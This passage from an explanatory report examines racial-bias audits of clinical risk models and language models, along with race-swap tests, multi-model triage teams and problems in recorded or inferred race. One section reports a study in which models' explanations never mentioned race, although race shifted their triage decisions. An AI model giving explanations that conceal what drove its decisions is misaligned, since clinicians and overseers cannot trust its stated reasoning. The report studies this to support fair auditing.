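Stanford's model looks much more sensitive than Epic's, but the comparison favours it in three ways. Its threshold was lower. Clinicians could also see its flag when they answered the surprise question, and one of the two cancer doctors sometimes consulted it for patients with rarer cancers, so the tool may have influenced the answers used to judge it. And because the researchers could not retrieve Epic's past daily scores, on the cancer wards they compared its scores from a single day in June 2021 with answers that doctors gave two to nine months later, when some patients may have been much sicker.

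The surprise question also predicts deaths inconsistently. In earlier studies, its sensitivity for deaths ranged from 12% to 93%. A doctor may not be surprised when a patient with a 30% risk of death dies, so a model that flags fewer patients than doctors do isn't necessarily underestimating risk.

The main racial finding concerns Hispanic men whose recorded race was "Other". On the cancer wards, doctors gave a positive answer for 13 hospital stays by these men, and the Epic model flagged none of them. Its sensitivity for all patients there was 27%, and a model with that sensitivity would miss all 13 only about 2% of the time. But Lu and colleagues checked dozens of groups, so they could expect a few results this extreme by chance. Some patients also had more than one stay, so the 13 stays may represent fewer than 13 men. They report low sensitivity for the same group in other settings, but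 each of those results is based on only one to three positive answers.

Age is another possible explanation. The Epic model also missed all 11 positive answers for cancer patients aged 21 to 40, and the audit didn't compare Hispanic men with other patients of the same age. Lu and colleagues think the model more likely underestimated these men's risk than doctors overestimated it, because doctors on the cancer wards gave positive answers about equally often for Hispanic patients and for patients overall. That is reasonable, but only death records could confirm it. Stanford could check them now, since the answers date from 2021 and 2022.

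### The cost of an audit

The Stanford audit took an average of 115 person-hours per setting, or about 344 in total, over 8 to 10 months. Processing and analysing the data took 48 of the 115 hours. Asking clinicians for answers took about 24 hours in each of the two settings that required it, and organising gifts of chocolate to encourage replies took about another 24. The clinicians spent about seven hours answering. The researchers estimated that a repeat would take 75 hours, since they had already written the code and presentations.

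The researchers lost about a quarter of the hospital answers for the Epic model and almost half for Stanford's when they linked the answers to the models' scores and patients' demographic data. If the losses were more common in one racial group, they could have created or hidden a performance gap.

After seeing the results, the people responsible for the programmes completed ten surveys. They cited poor demographic data as a barrier to routine audits in eight surveys, poor data quality in general in six, and lack of access to data in five. In all ten, they said that performance by group would affect their decision to use a model. But the respondents were co-authors of the audit, so their answers are weak evidence that audits change decisions elsewhere.

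If each audit takes 115 hours, auditing 20 tools would take one person more than a year. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI* (Runquist, 2026), an opinion piece for hospital leaders, proposes a tiered approach for small health systems and those that serve many poor or uninsured patients. It also offers a checklist for auditing a tool before buying it and sample clauses for vendor contracts.

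### A pregnancy model with half the members' race unknown

*Closing the Gap in High-Risk Pregnancy Care Using Machine Learning* (Mozannar, Utsumi and colleagues, 2023) presents a model developed for Independence Blue Cross, a health insurer in Philadelphia whose nurses support members with high-risk pregnancies by phone. The model uses insurance claims to predict diabetes and high blood pressure in pregnancy, two conditions the nurses thought they could help manage.

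The insurer had race data for only about 53% of members, so the audit left out almost half the people the model might flag. The researchers warn that the true error rates may differ from those they found.

| | White | Black | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a complication | 24.6% | 44.0% | 25.9% |
| Accuracy | 77.4% | 68.1% | 79.2% |
| AUC | 0.740 | 0.787 | 0.826 |
| Sensitivity | 27.1% | 36.6% | 30.0% |

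Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, is lowest for Black patients, but it depends heavily on how common complications are. A model that never predicted a complication would be right for 75.4% of White patients and 56.0% of Black patients. The real model is 2 percentage points more accurate than that for White patients and 12 points more accurate for Black patients. Its AUC and sensitivity are higher for Black patients than for White patients. But because complications are more common among Black patients, the model misses a complication in about 28 of every 100 Black patients, compared with 18 of every 100 White patients.

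These figures are less certain than they appear. The test data included only about 140 Black patients. The researchers also made several predictions for each patient over time, and their confidence intervals seem to treat each prediction as if it came from a different patient, which would make the intervals too narrow.

The audit used past claims, so it can't show how nurses would use the model. The researchers tested that separately by asking two nurses to judge 18 patients at a time, with and without the model's predictions. One nurse's accuracy rose from 56% to 72% with the predictions and the other's from 33% to 56%, but neither increase was statistically significant. The test was also far too small to compare racial groups.

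### Monitoring after deployment

A model that performs equally well across groups when a hospital adopts it may stop doing so as patients, treatments and record-keeping change. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Real world deployment of a pancreatic cancer risk model*, simulated routine use of a model at Kaiser Permanente Southern California. They had developed it on records from 2007 to 2017 and applied it in 53 weekly batches to patients seen in 2020. Because the study used past records, the scores didn't affect anyone's care.

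Refitting the model to data from 2018 and 2019 improved its ranking of patients and its calibration. Calibration was worst for Black patients, but improved when the researchers filled in missing values by combining new patients' records with the original development data. This method also needed the most computing time. Missing data had become more common, with body mass index unknown for 12% of patients in 2018–2019 and 22% in 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. A performance gap can therefore appear in an unchanged model if one group's records become less complete.

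Frequent audits by race are difficult when the outcome is rare. The 350,677 patients from 2020 had 253 pancreatic cancers, or about five a week. Black patients were 9.4% of the group, so at the average cancer rate they would have only about one case every two weeks. The researchers also followed patients for up to 18 months to see who developed cancer. A hospital could still check every week how many patients the model flags in each racial group and how many have missing inputs, because neither check requires knowing who developed cancer. A sudden change would give the hospital a reason to investigate long before it had enough cancers to compare, though it wouldn't prove that the model was at fault.

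### Whether patients fare better

None of these audits measured whether using the tool improved patients' health. Obermeyer and colleagues came closest, because they knew who joined the programme, but they didn't compare how much Black and White patients gained from it. Lu and colleagues didn't report whether flagged patients had a conversation about their care, or whether they later got the care they wanted.

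A tool can perform equally well for two groups and still lead to unequal care. Suppose a score flags 70% of the patients who need a call from a nurse in each group, but nurses call 90% of those flagged patients in one group and 60% in the other. Then 63% of the patients who need a call get one in the first group, and 42% in the second. A hospital can find this gap by recording who gets a call. To learn whether the calls work, it also has to compare patients who get them with similar patients who don't, for example by introducing the tool at some clinics before others.

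Even a care-management score that measures need fairly could direct nurses to patients who are too ill for extra appointments to help.

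## Experiments that change only the patient's stated race

In a race-swap test, the auditor gives a language model the same case twice and changes only the patient's stated race, for example from "a 47-year-old White male" to "a 47-year-old Black male". The audits described earlier compare different patients, who may differ in more than race.

This method comes from paired job-application studies. In the best-known one, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés, randomly giving each a White-sounding or Black-sounding name. Résumés with White-sounding names received about 50% more calls for interviews.

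A race-swap test compares the care a model assigns to each version of a patient. It doesn't measure accuracy, so it needs no label giving the correct answer. If a patient should be at level 3 on a five-level triage scale, where level 1 is the most urgent, a model that puts the Black version at level 2 and the White version at level 4 is off by one level for both, but the Black patient would see a doctor much sooner. A model that puts both at level 5 passes the test but endangers both patients.

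### GPT-4 and the Mount Sinai study

Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, took 19 teaching cases in which race and gender shouldn't affect the likely diagnoses, wrote each for eight combinations of race and gender, and ran every version 25 times. GPT-4 recommended advanced imaging, such as CT or MRI, for 34% of Black patients and 43% of White patients. Race also affected where it ranked the correct diagnosis in six of the 19 cases. In one case, a sexually active teenager had a sore throat caused by glandular fever. GPT-4 ranked glandular fever first every time for White patients, but only 42 times out of 50 for Black men and 32 for Hispanic and Asian men, and ranked gonorrhoea first the rest of the time.

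GPT-4 didn't disadvantage the same group every time. On a separate set of vignettes, it rated White men as more likely than Black, Hispanic or Asian patients to be exaggerating their pain, but rated Black men as more likely than women of any race to be abusing a prescription opioid. No group got consistently worse diagnoses across the cases. Running a case 25 times is a good test of how GPT-4 handles that case but not of how it would handle others, so 19 cases are a small basis for a general conclusion.

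Mahmud Omar and others at Mount Sinai in New York published a much larger test in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), they gave nine models 32 versions of each of 1,000 emergency cases and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations on triage, tests, treatment and mental health assessment. The versions varied the patient's race, income, housing, sexual orientation and gender identity. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that the researchers compared each model's answers with a baseline set by doctors and with its answer to a version without these descriptions.

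According to the summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models more often directed patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. They also recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients with high incomes. The pattern for Black patients differs from that of GPT-4, which recommended less imaging for them.

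### Patients invented by the models

Zack and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to make up patients with 18 different conditions. Of 1,000 invented patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that is more common in people of African ancestry, 966 were Black. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with two later models that reason before they answer, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. They counted a condition as misrepresented if any group's share differed from US figures by more than 20 percentage points.

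| | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions with race misrepresented | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Conditions with gender misrepresented | 12 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| Median excess of Black patients | 15 points | 44 points | 31 points |

The newer models did worse than GPT-4 on race but not on gender. The comparison is rough, because Docking and colleagues took the GPT-4 figures from the earlier study instead of running GPT-4 with their own prompts.

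This isn't a race-swap test, and it doesn't show that the models would treat real patients differently. Docking and colleagues acknowledge that a model asked for one patient may describe the most typical one. If 60% of people with a disease are women, 1,000 separate requests could produce 1,000 women. The results matter most to medical schools that use invented cases for teaching and to developers who train other models on such cases.

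### Changes that have nothing to do with race

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If the triage level changes when an auditor changes the patient's stated race, a single pair of answers can't show whether race caused the change.

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 16 invented cases through a model ten times each, without changing anything, to measure how often its decisions varied. The decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

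They also show that counting changed answers is a poor way to detect a racial difference. Suppose a model admits the White version of a patient to hospital in 50% of runs and the Black version in 60%. Two runs of the White version will disagree 50% of the time (2 × 0.5 × 0.5), and two runs of the Black version 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), for an average of 49%. One run of each will disagree 50% of the time (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6). In general,

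disagreement between versions = average disagreement within versions + (difference in probability)²

A 10-point difference in the chance of admission therefore adds only one point to the share of changed answers. The direction of the changes is more informative, because if race has no effect, the changed answers should favour each version about equally often.

### Names, labels and pain

In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (November 2026) measured this randomness in an audit of 17 models, some in several configurations. They used six cases of their own and 50 from an earlier collection. Some versions of the cases stated the patient's race and sex, while in others only a name hinted at race. Doctors in the US undertreat pain in Black patients, so a model trained on their records might do the same.

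Changing the patient's stated race mostly didn't change the answers. None of 1,386 comparisons with a White man was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. On the 50 cases, the largest difference in rated pain was 0.17 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Within single configurations, six differences passed a less strict correction, and all six were higher pain ratings or more opioids for Black patients. The results on opioids were less precise, so moderate differences in opioid treatment remain possible. Differences between configurations were far larger. The same White man was given the high opioid dose in 6% of answers under one configuration and 93% under another.

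Two of the audit's design choices are useful for other audits. In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied it every time. A copied rating can't reveal bias, so Young and Matthews removed the patients' ratings. They also used more than one name per group. One model seemed to rate the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of White men, but the difference almost disappeared when the White man was named Todd Walsh instead of Greg Baker. If they had used only Greg Baker, they could have mistaken the effect of one name for a racial difference.

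### Teams of models

Developers increasingly combine several copies of a model into a team that discusses a case before deciding. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether discussion removes racial differences. They took 120 emergency cases from a public collection of US hospital records and wrote five versions of each, labelling the patient White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, or giving no race. They built teams from five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each team had five copies of one model, which answered separately and then discussed the case for two rounds before a final step used their answers to make the decision. Depending on the team's structure, each copy could read the answers of all the others, of its two neighbours in a ring, or of the copy before it in a chain, or all discussion went through one central copy.

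The table compares the Black and White versions. The first two results columns show the separate answers, before any discussion. The last two show the average gap in the teams' decisions, measured in triage levels. A positive number means more urgent care for the Black version.

| Model | Triage level changed | Black version more urgent : White version more urgent | Team gap | Team gap after a warning about bias |
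|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 7.3% | 80 : 25 | 0.050 | 0.061 |
| Mistral | 10.6% | 127 : 26 | 0.042 | 0.065 |
| MedGemma | 8.1% | 93 : 24 | 0.047 | 0.074 |
| Phi-4 | 6.2% | 63 : 26 | 0.033 | 0.078 |
| Llama | 7.6% | 99 : 11 | 0.049 | 0.076 |

Between 6.2% and 10.6% of answers changed, but some models change their answers at least as often when the input stays the same. Random changes should favour each race about equally, though, and these favoured the Black version 462 times and the White version 112 times. The difference of 350 is about 5% of all 7,200 comparisons.

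Wang and colleagues ran each of the 20 combinations of model and team structure three times. The Black versions got more urgent triage on average than the White ones in 57 of the 60 runs, and the other three showed no gap. The Hispanic and Asian versions also got slightly more urgent triage than the White ones in nearly every combination.

The average gap was small, between 0.019 and 0.069 of a triage level depending on the combination. A gap of 0.05 means that changing the label from "White" to "Black" for 100 patients would move about five more of them up one level than down. A one-level change may decide whether a patient sees a doctor at once or waits.

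The 60 runs are weaker evidence than they seem because they all used the same 120 cases. A case close to the boundary between two levels could produce a gap in run after run. The agreement between five models from different developers makes a fluke unlikely. But the size of the gap in other hospitals' cases is uncertain, and Wang and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the gap.

Their claim that every model has some team structure that enlarges the gap is less convincing. The copies gave their first answers before the structure could affect them, so the gap in those answers should be the same in all four structures. For Mistral, however, it ranged from 0.022 to 0.086, so chance alone can evidently change the gap by more than most of the effects they attribute to discussion.

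Accuracy was nearly equal for the Black and White versions. On the 60 cases for which the study compared the teams' decisions with the hospital's recorded triage level, the average error differed between versions by at most 0.044 of a level. When the models answered alone, they matched the recorded level only 35% to 44% of the time for either version, and their mistakes were more often too little urgency than too much. Rating the Black versions as more urgent therefore tended to bring them slightly closer to the recorded level, so part of the problem may be that White patients would wait too long.

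### What failed to remove the gap and what reduced it

Telling the final step to ignore race changed the gap by no more than about 0.02 of a level in any combination, with no consistent improvement. Removing the patient's race from the text that the final step read did no better. The case of a 47-year-old man with a fever two days after a medical procedure shows why. All five copies of Qwen3 put the White version at level 3. Three put the Black version at level 2, and the other two changed their answers to level 2 after one round of discussion. For each version, the final step then received five identical answers, so the difference was already present even though none of the copies had mentioned race.

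Reading the models' explanations wouldn't have revealed the influence of race either. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues asked two models to explain every answer, and none of the 1,983 explanations for decisions that differed by race mentioned race.

Warning every copy about racial stereotypes before it answered widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. Zack and colleagues saw a similar effect when they told GPT-4 to avoid bias in inventing patients. It produced too many Black and female patients for every disease. Perhaps a warning about discrimination leads a model to treat the word "Black" as a reason to give more care. Developers train many models to avoid bias, which might also explain why newer models lean this way without a warning, but none of these experiments tested that.

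Hiding the patient's race from every copy of the model eliminated the gap by design and left accuracy about the same. Wang and colleagues prefer to give each copy a different racial version of the patient. When every copy could read all the others, this cut the difference between the copy that saw a Black patient and the copy that saw a White one by 67% to 94%. When the copies were arranged in a chain, it widened the difference in three of the five models. The method takes more work than deleting the patient's race, and their results give little reason to choose it when deletion is possible. They argue that it could help when the text still hints at race in other ways, but they didn't test it on such text.

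Further training may also make a model less sensitive to irrelevant details. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, added one line of background, such as the patient's race, insurance or means of arrival, to children's emergency cases. A small model changed its triage level 16.0% of the time before training on triage cases and 5.3% afterward. Larger models and models built for medicine didn't consistently change their answers less often. These figures combine all kinds of background, and the original cases had no added line, so some changes may be reactions to any extra text. Comparing versions of a case that differ only in whether the patient is described as Black or White would isolate the effect of race.

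### Whether an experiment can switch race

Real patients differ in more than their stated race. Medical notes can also hint at race through a name, a language, an address or a doctor's choice of words, and a model may react to each cue differently. Young and Matthews cite an experiment with 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group changed models' answers in ways that only partly overlapped. A race-swap test measures the reaction to one cue, so its result doesn't estimate the gap patients would experience in a hospital.

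A patient's race may also be clinically relevant. A model that considers sarcoidosis sooner for a Black patient with suggestive symptoms may be right to do so. Zack and colleagues tried to avoid this problem when choosing cases. They also found that GPT-4 didn't consistently rank the correct disease higher for groups in which it is more common, so prevalence didn't justify the differences in its rankings. For a separate test of sex, Wang and colleagues selected cases in which sex shouldn't matter, but they don't describe doing the same for race. Race seems irrelevant in the case of the man with a fever. Doctors could review the other cases in which the triage level changed and judge how many of the changes had a medical reason.

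Some critics reject the premise of the experiment. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019) that race is not a trait an experimenter can switch while the rest of a person stays the same. On this view, being Black in the United States consists partly of social facts, such as how other people and institutions treat a person. Suppose a Black woman's record shows few past appointments because her neighbourhood never had a clinic. Changing her label to "White" and keeping the record doesn't produce the patient she would have been if she were White, and there may be no fact about who that patient is. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart raise a related objection in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021). They argue that a claim about how an algorithm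 would treat someone of another race depends on a theory of what race is, and that the usual methods can require an incoherent theory.

Defenders reply that the experiment doesn't need to change anyone's race. James Greiner and Donald Rubin, in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011), propose studying the effect of race as the decision-maker perceives it. An experimenter can change the name on a résumé from "Emily" to "Lakisha", and an employer who reads it will form a different belief about the applicant. The reply is even stronger for a language model, since the text is all it receives. Bellibatlu and colleagues likewise describe their method as testing whether a model's action stays the same when the description changes, not what would happen if the patient's race were different.

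The reply succeeds, but it justifies only the conclusion that the word "Black" changed a model's decision, not the broader conclusion that the model treats Black patients fairly or unfairly. It also leaves open which reactions to the word are wrong. The same word can lead a model to suggest sarcoidosis or to flag possible drug abuse, and judging those reactions takes medical knowledge and a view of what makes a decision discriminatory. Kohler-Hausmann's objection is therefore a good reason to interpret race-swap tests narrowly, but not to stop using them. Whichever account of race is correct, a hospital has reason to fix a model that moves a patient up the queue because of a word that has no bearing on the illness.

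### The contrast with X-rays, and newer models

Chest X-ray models missed disease more often in Black patients, but in most of the later tests, language models recommended the same care for Black patients or slightly more. These results are compatible because a race-swap test measures only how a model responds to a stated race, and the X-ray models were never given one.

A single language model could have both problems. Suppose doctors leave an important symptom out of their notes more often for Black patients. The model would then miss serious illness more often in those patients, but a race-swap test wouldn't detect this because both versions of the note would omit the symptom. If the word "Black" also made the model more cautious, the two errors might partly cancel out. Detecting both problems would take an audit of real notes with reliable labels, as well as a race-swap test.

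None of these audits tested the strongest models of late 2026. Young and Matthews used smaller commercial models, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and open-weight models. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 radiology cases, each with eight combinations of race and sex. Unlike most race-swap tests, it measured accuracy. Four of the ten significant drops in accuracy affected Black patients. An even split among the four racial groups would give two or three each, so this is weak evidence that Black patients fare worst. Asking the models to reason step by step left no significant differences.

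A test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026, found no significant effect of race in 960 triage answers, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). A test of that size could easily miss a shift as small as the one Wang and colleagues found. A much larger problem was that the service underestimated the urgency of 52% of true emergencies.

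## Studies of how race is recorded

An audit of real patients relies on the racial category in their medical records, which depends on what options a form offered, who filled it in, and when. A race-swap test avoids recording errors because the auditor writes the patient's race into the case.

### Where the categories come from

The usual US racial categories come from a federal statistical standard, not from medicine. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued the standard in 1977, largely because federal agencies had new duties to enforce civil rights laws. It listed four races (American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White) and a separate choice between Hispanic and not Hispanic. People of mixed background went into the category that best matched how their community saw them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions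 to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026). A 1997 revision gave preference to people's own answers, let them choose more than one race, and separated Asian people from Pacific Islanders.

In its second revision of the standard, OMB (2024) merged the separate questions on race and Hispanic ethnicity into one question with seven categories, and people can select as many as apply. The new category is Middle Eastern or North African, which the 1997 standard counted as White. People can now select "Hispanic or Latino" alone. Under the old format, many Hispanic people left the race question blank or chose "Some Other Race" where a form offered it. Critics of the merger feared that Black Latinos would select only "Hispanic or Latino" and be left out of counts of Black people. The standard also requires agencies to collect finer categories by default, and it describes its categories as sociopolitical,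 not biological or genetic.

The 2024 standard remains in effect, but its adoption has slowed. OMB (2025) moved the deadline for updating existing forms from March to September 2029, and OMB (2026) gave agencies until March 2027 to submit their plans. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Census Bureau said it would use the 1997 categories in the 2027 American Community Survey, its large annual household survey. In September the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) proposed restricting demographic questions in the census, on the grounds that the count should be "colorblind". Under this proposal, the 2030 census would not include questions about race or ethnicity. Contreras (2026), in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*, reports that other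 surveys could still include them, and that the bureau could take people's race from government records instead. Public comments closed on 2 November, and the administration is due to send Congress its planned census topics by 1 April 2027, according to NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026).

Other countries use different categories. The 2021 census of England and Wales offered 19 ethnic groups under five headings: Asian, Black, Mixed, White and Other. It had no Hispanic category and put Arab under "Other". Most people counted as Asian had South Asian origins, so an audit of "Asian" patients in London would test a model on people of largely different origins from those in a Los Angeles audit. French law forbids collecting data on race or ethnic origin, with narrow exceptions. In 2007 France's Constitutional Council ruled that studies of diversity could use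 objective facts but could not be based on race or ethnic origin. An auditor there could compare patients by country of birth, but this would put Black and White patients born in Paris in the same group.

### Three things called race

"Race" in a dataset can mean what patients call themselves, what a clerk or clinician sees, or what software infers from a name and address. A medical record rarely shows which of these it contains. Hospitals often require staff to ask, but Freed, Bogan and colleagues (2024), in *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems*, note that some staff are uncomfortable asking and enter their best guess.

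In a study of whether doctors treat patients differently because of how they look, the race a doctor perceives may matter more than the race the patient would have reported. *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023), which studies variation within broad racial categories, cites several sociologists who want researchers to distinguish self-identified race from perceived race. Most audits can't do this because the record has one field for both.

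### Records compared with people's own answers

In the largest comparison, *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information*, Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026) linked the primary care records of 5.86 million US patients to the patients' answers in censuses and Census Bureau surveys. Race was missing from 19.3% of the medical records, ranging from 17.7% for White patients to 35.2% for Asian patients and 39.1% for Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. Among patients whose race was recorded in both sources, the two entries differed for 8.0%.

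Error rates varied widely around that average. By the study's counts, about 7% of the patients whom practices recorded as White had a different category in the census data, compared with about 82% of those recorded as Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. An audit that used the practices' records to define the latter group would have tested the model mostly on patients whose census category was different.

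Freed and colleagues asked the parents of 4,333 children at three Michigan health systems to fill in a form with the same options as the system's records. The table shows how often the records agreed with the parents, after the researchers merged the options into broad categories.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial options on the form | 17 | 6 | 49 |
| Race missing from the record | 2% | 10% | 8% |
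| Black children recorded as Black | 90% | 71% | 91% |
| White children recorded as White | 96% | 87% | 77% |
| Asian children recorded as Asian | 79% | 52% | 44% |
| Middle Eastern children recorded as such | 16% | no such option | 56% |
| Hispanic children recorded as Hispanic | 81% | 79% | 33% |

In all three systems, at least 97% of the children recorded as Black were Black according to their parents. The records missed many Black children but misclassified few others as Black. An audit could therefore measure performance well for the Black children it identified without measuring it for the rest. In system A, 33 of the 51 Middle Eastern children were recorded as White, their category under the 1997 standard.

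These studies treat the patient's or parent's answer as correct, but those answers also change. Of 4.84 million people in the linked data with answers from more than one census between 2000 and 2020, 7.2% had different categories in different years. The figure was 5.1% for people in both the 2020 census and a survey from 2019 to 2022. Not all of these people changed their minds, because one person usually answers for a whole household and the wording of the questions changed. Ouyang and colleagues still conclude that neither source can be the standard for judging the other, and these figures support that conclusion.

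### How errors change a measured gap

Suppose a model's true sensitivity is 80% in group A and 60% in group B, and that 15% of the sick patients recorded in each group belong to the other. Measured sensitivity is then 0.85 × 80 + 0.15 × 60 = 77% in group A, and 0.85 × 60 + 0.15 × 80 = 63% in group B. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 14. In general,

measured gap = true gap × (1 − *a* − *b*)

where *a* and *b* are the shares of each recorded group that belong to the other. Adding patients doesn't help, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

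The formula assumes that there are only two groups. If some of the patients recorded in group B come from a third group for which the model works even worse, they lower group B's measured performance and widen the gap. The formula also assumes that the model works as well for misrecorded patients as for everyone else in their true group, which fails if recording errors depend on patients' health or care.

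Errors in recorded race can distort a fairness audit when they are more common among patients for whom the model performs worse. *Health plan administrative records versus birth certificate records* found that a large health plan's race data were more accurate for children with more medical visits, because staff had more chances to update them. A model may also predict better for patients with more visits, because it has more information about them. Suppose two groups each have 100 sick patients, of whom 50 visit often and 50 rarely, and the model catches 90% of the frequent visitors and 50% of the rest. Its sensitivity is 70% in both groups. Now suppose the hospital wrongly records 20 of group B's infrequent visitors as group A. Group B's measured sensitivity rises to 75% (60 of 80) and group A's falls to 67% (80 of 120), so the audit shows a gap of 8 points where there is none. If the model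 were slightly better for group B, the same errors would make the gap look larger than it is.

Errors in recorded race also distort disease rates, raising some and lowering others. *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Hospital Discharge Data* examined severe complications of childbirth in Florida. Statewide, misrecording inflated the rate for American Indian and Alaska Native women and made little difference for other groups. Within individual hospitals, it appeared to lower the rates for White, Hispanic, and Asian or Pacific Islander women.

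### Race inferred from name and address

When records lack race, auditors in the US often infer it using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. The method starts with the races that people with the patient's surname reported in the census, then adjusts for the racial makeup of the patient's neighbourhood. Suppose 40% of people with a surname are Black and 60% are White, and a Black American is three times as likely as a White American to live in that neighbourhood. The odds that the patient is Black are 0.4 × 3 to 0.6 × 1, or two to one, which is a probability of 67%. The method assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race.

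*De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) cites AUCs of 0.93 to 0.95 for surname-based methods of identifying White, Black, Hispanic, and Asian or Pacific Islander people, but only 0.77 for multiracial people and 0.61 for American Indians and Alaska Natives. Ouyang and colleagues point out that most versions of these methods can't separate Asian people from Pacific Islanders because the Census Bureau's 2010 surname tables still use the combined category from 1977.

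An auditor can put each patient in the most likely racial group, or count each patient partly in every group, in proportion to the probabilities. Either method can mismeasure the gap between groups. For example, 200 sick patients might have surnames that reveal nothing about their race. Half live in a neighbourhood where 80% of the patients are Black and 20% White, and half in one where the proportions are reversed. The table shows the gap between Black and White patients in the share of cases the model misses.

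| What the misses depend on | True gap | Likeliest group | Weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood (40% missed in the first, 20% in the second) | 12 points | 20 points | 12 points |
| Race (40% of Black patients missed, 20% of White patients) | 20 points | 12 points | 7 points |

Weighting by inferred race measures the gap exactly when the model's misses depend only on neighbourhood, but it does worse than guessing when they depend on race itself. The inference can't distinguish a Black patient from a White neighbour with an equally uninformative name, so weighting averages away any difference in how well the model performs for them. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) found a similar pattern in audits that use inferred race as a category in a regression. Estimates for other groups usually moved towards the majority group's result, shrinking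 the gaps, even when the inference was accurate overall. Correlated errors could also produce a false gap.

Wastvedt and colleagues worked out how far a weighted estimate is off. For the share of cases missed in one group,

error = [(1 − *w*) × *m* × *e*₁ − *w* × (1 − *m*) × *e*₂] ÷ *s*

where *w* is the group's weighted estimate, *m* is the share of cases missed among all patients, and *s* is the group's true share of the patients with the condition. The other two terms are the average error in the group's probabilities, *e*₁ among missed patients and *e*₂ among those the model caught. In the table's second row, the inference makes Black patients 56% of the missed cases when they are really 67%, and 47% of the caught cases when they are really 43%. The formula gives an error of −6.4 points, which is the difference between the weighted estimate of 33.6% and the true 40%.

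An auditor without data on patients' real race can't know *e*₁ or *e*₂. Wastvedt and colleagues therefore try a range of values for each and report the range of results, taking *s* from published disease rates. The correction works only if the real errors lie within the chosen range and the published rates are right. They also derive an upper limit on the error that doesn't require choosing a range, but it holds only if the net error in the probabilities is no larger among missed patients than among all patients with the condition. That assumption fails in the second row, where the inferred numbers of sick Black and White patients are correct overall, so the limit would be zero.

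The researchers applied the correction to a model that predicts osteoporosis diagnoses after a fracture, using data on 100,000 women on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. If errors in inferred race were unrelated to the model's mistakes, some differences in false positive rates remained even with large errors in the race probabilities. If the two were perfectly correlated and the inferred group sizes were off by 20%, the ranges for all four groups overlapped. The researchers excluded two other groups because they couldn't find reliable osteoporosis rates for them. They favour the assumption that the errors are unrelated, since having an unusual surname for one's race shouldn't affect whether one has osteoporosis. This holds for the disease itself but less clearly for recorded diagnoses, because where a woman lives can affect whether she is tested after a fracture.

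### Other, Unknown and multiracial

The "Other" category often includes people from the groups an audit compares. In Michigan's system B, 201 children were recorded as "Other", but only 73 of their parents chose that category. Another 43 said their child was White, 38 Black, 13 Asian, and 10 American Indian or Pacific Islander, while 24 gave no race. In total, 60 of the system's 265 Black children were recorded as "Other" or had no recorded race, so an audit that excluded "Other" and "Unknown" would lose 23% of the Black children. The old two-question format may also explain why some Hispanic men were recorded as "Other" in the Stanford audit of end-of-life models.

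Dropping patients with no recorded race is safe only if they resemble the rest of their group, and in the linked primary care data they didn't. When race was taken from medical records, type 2 diabetes was 1.4 percentage points more common among Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders than among White patients, a difference that chance could explain. The gap was 5.5 points when race was taken from census answers. One reason was that White patients with no recorded race had an unusually low rate of diabetes (7.1%), which lowered the White average once the census data identified them as White.

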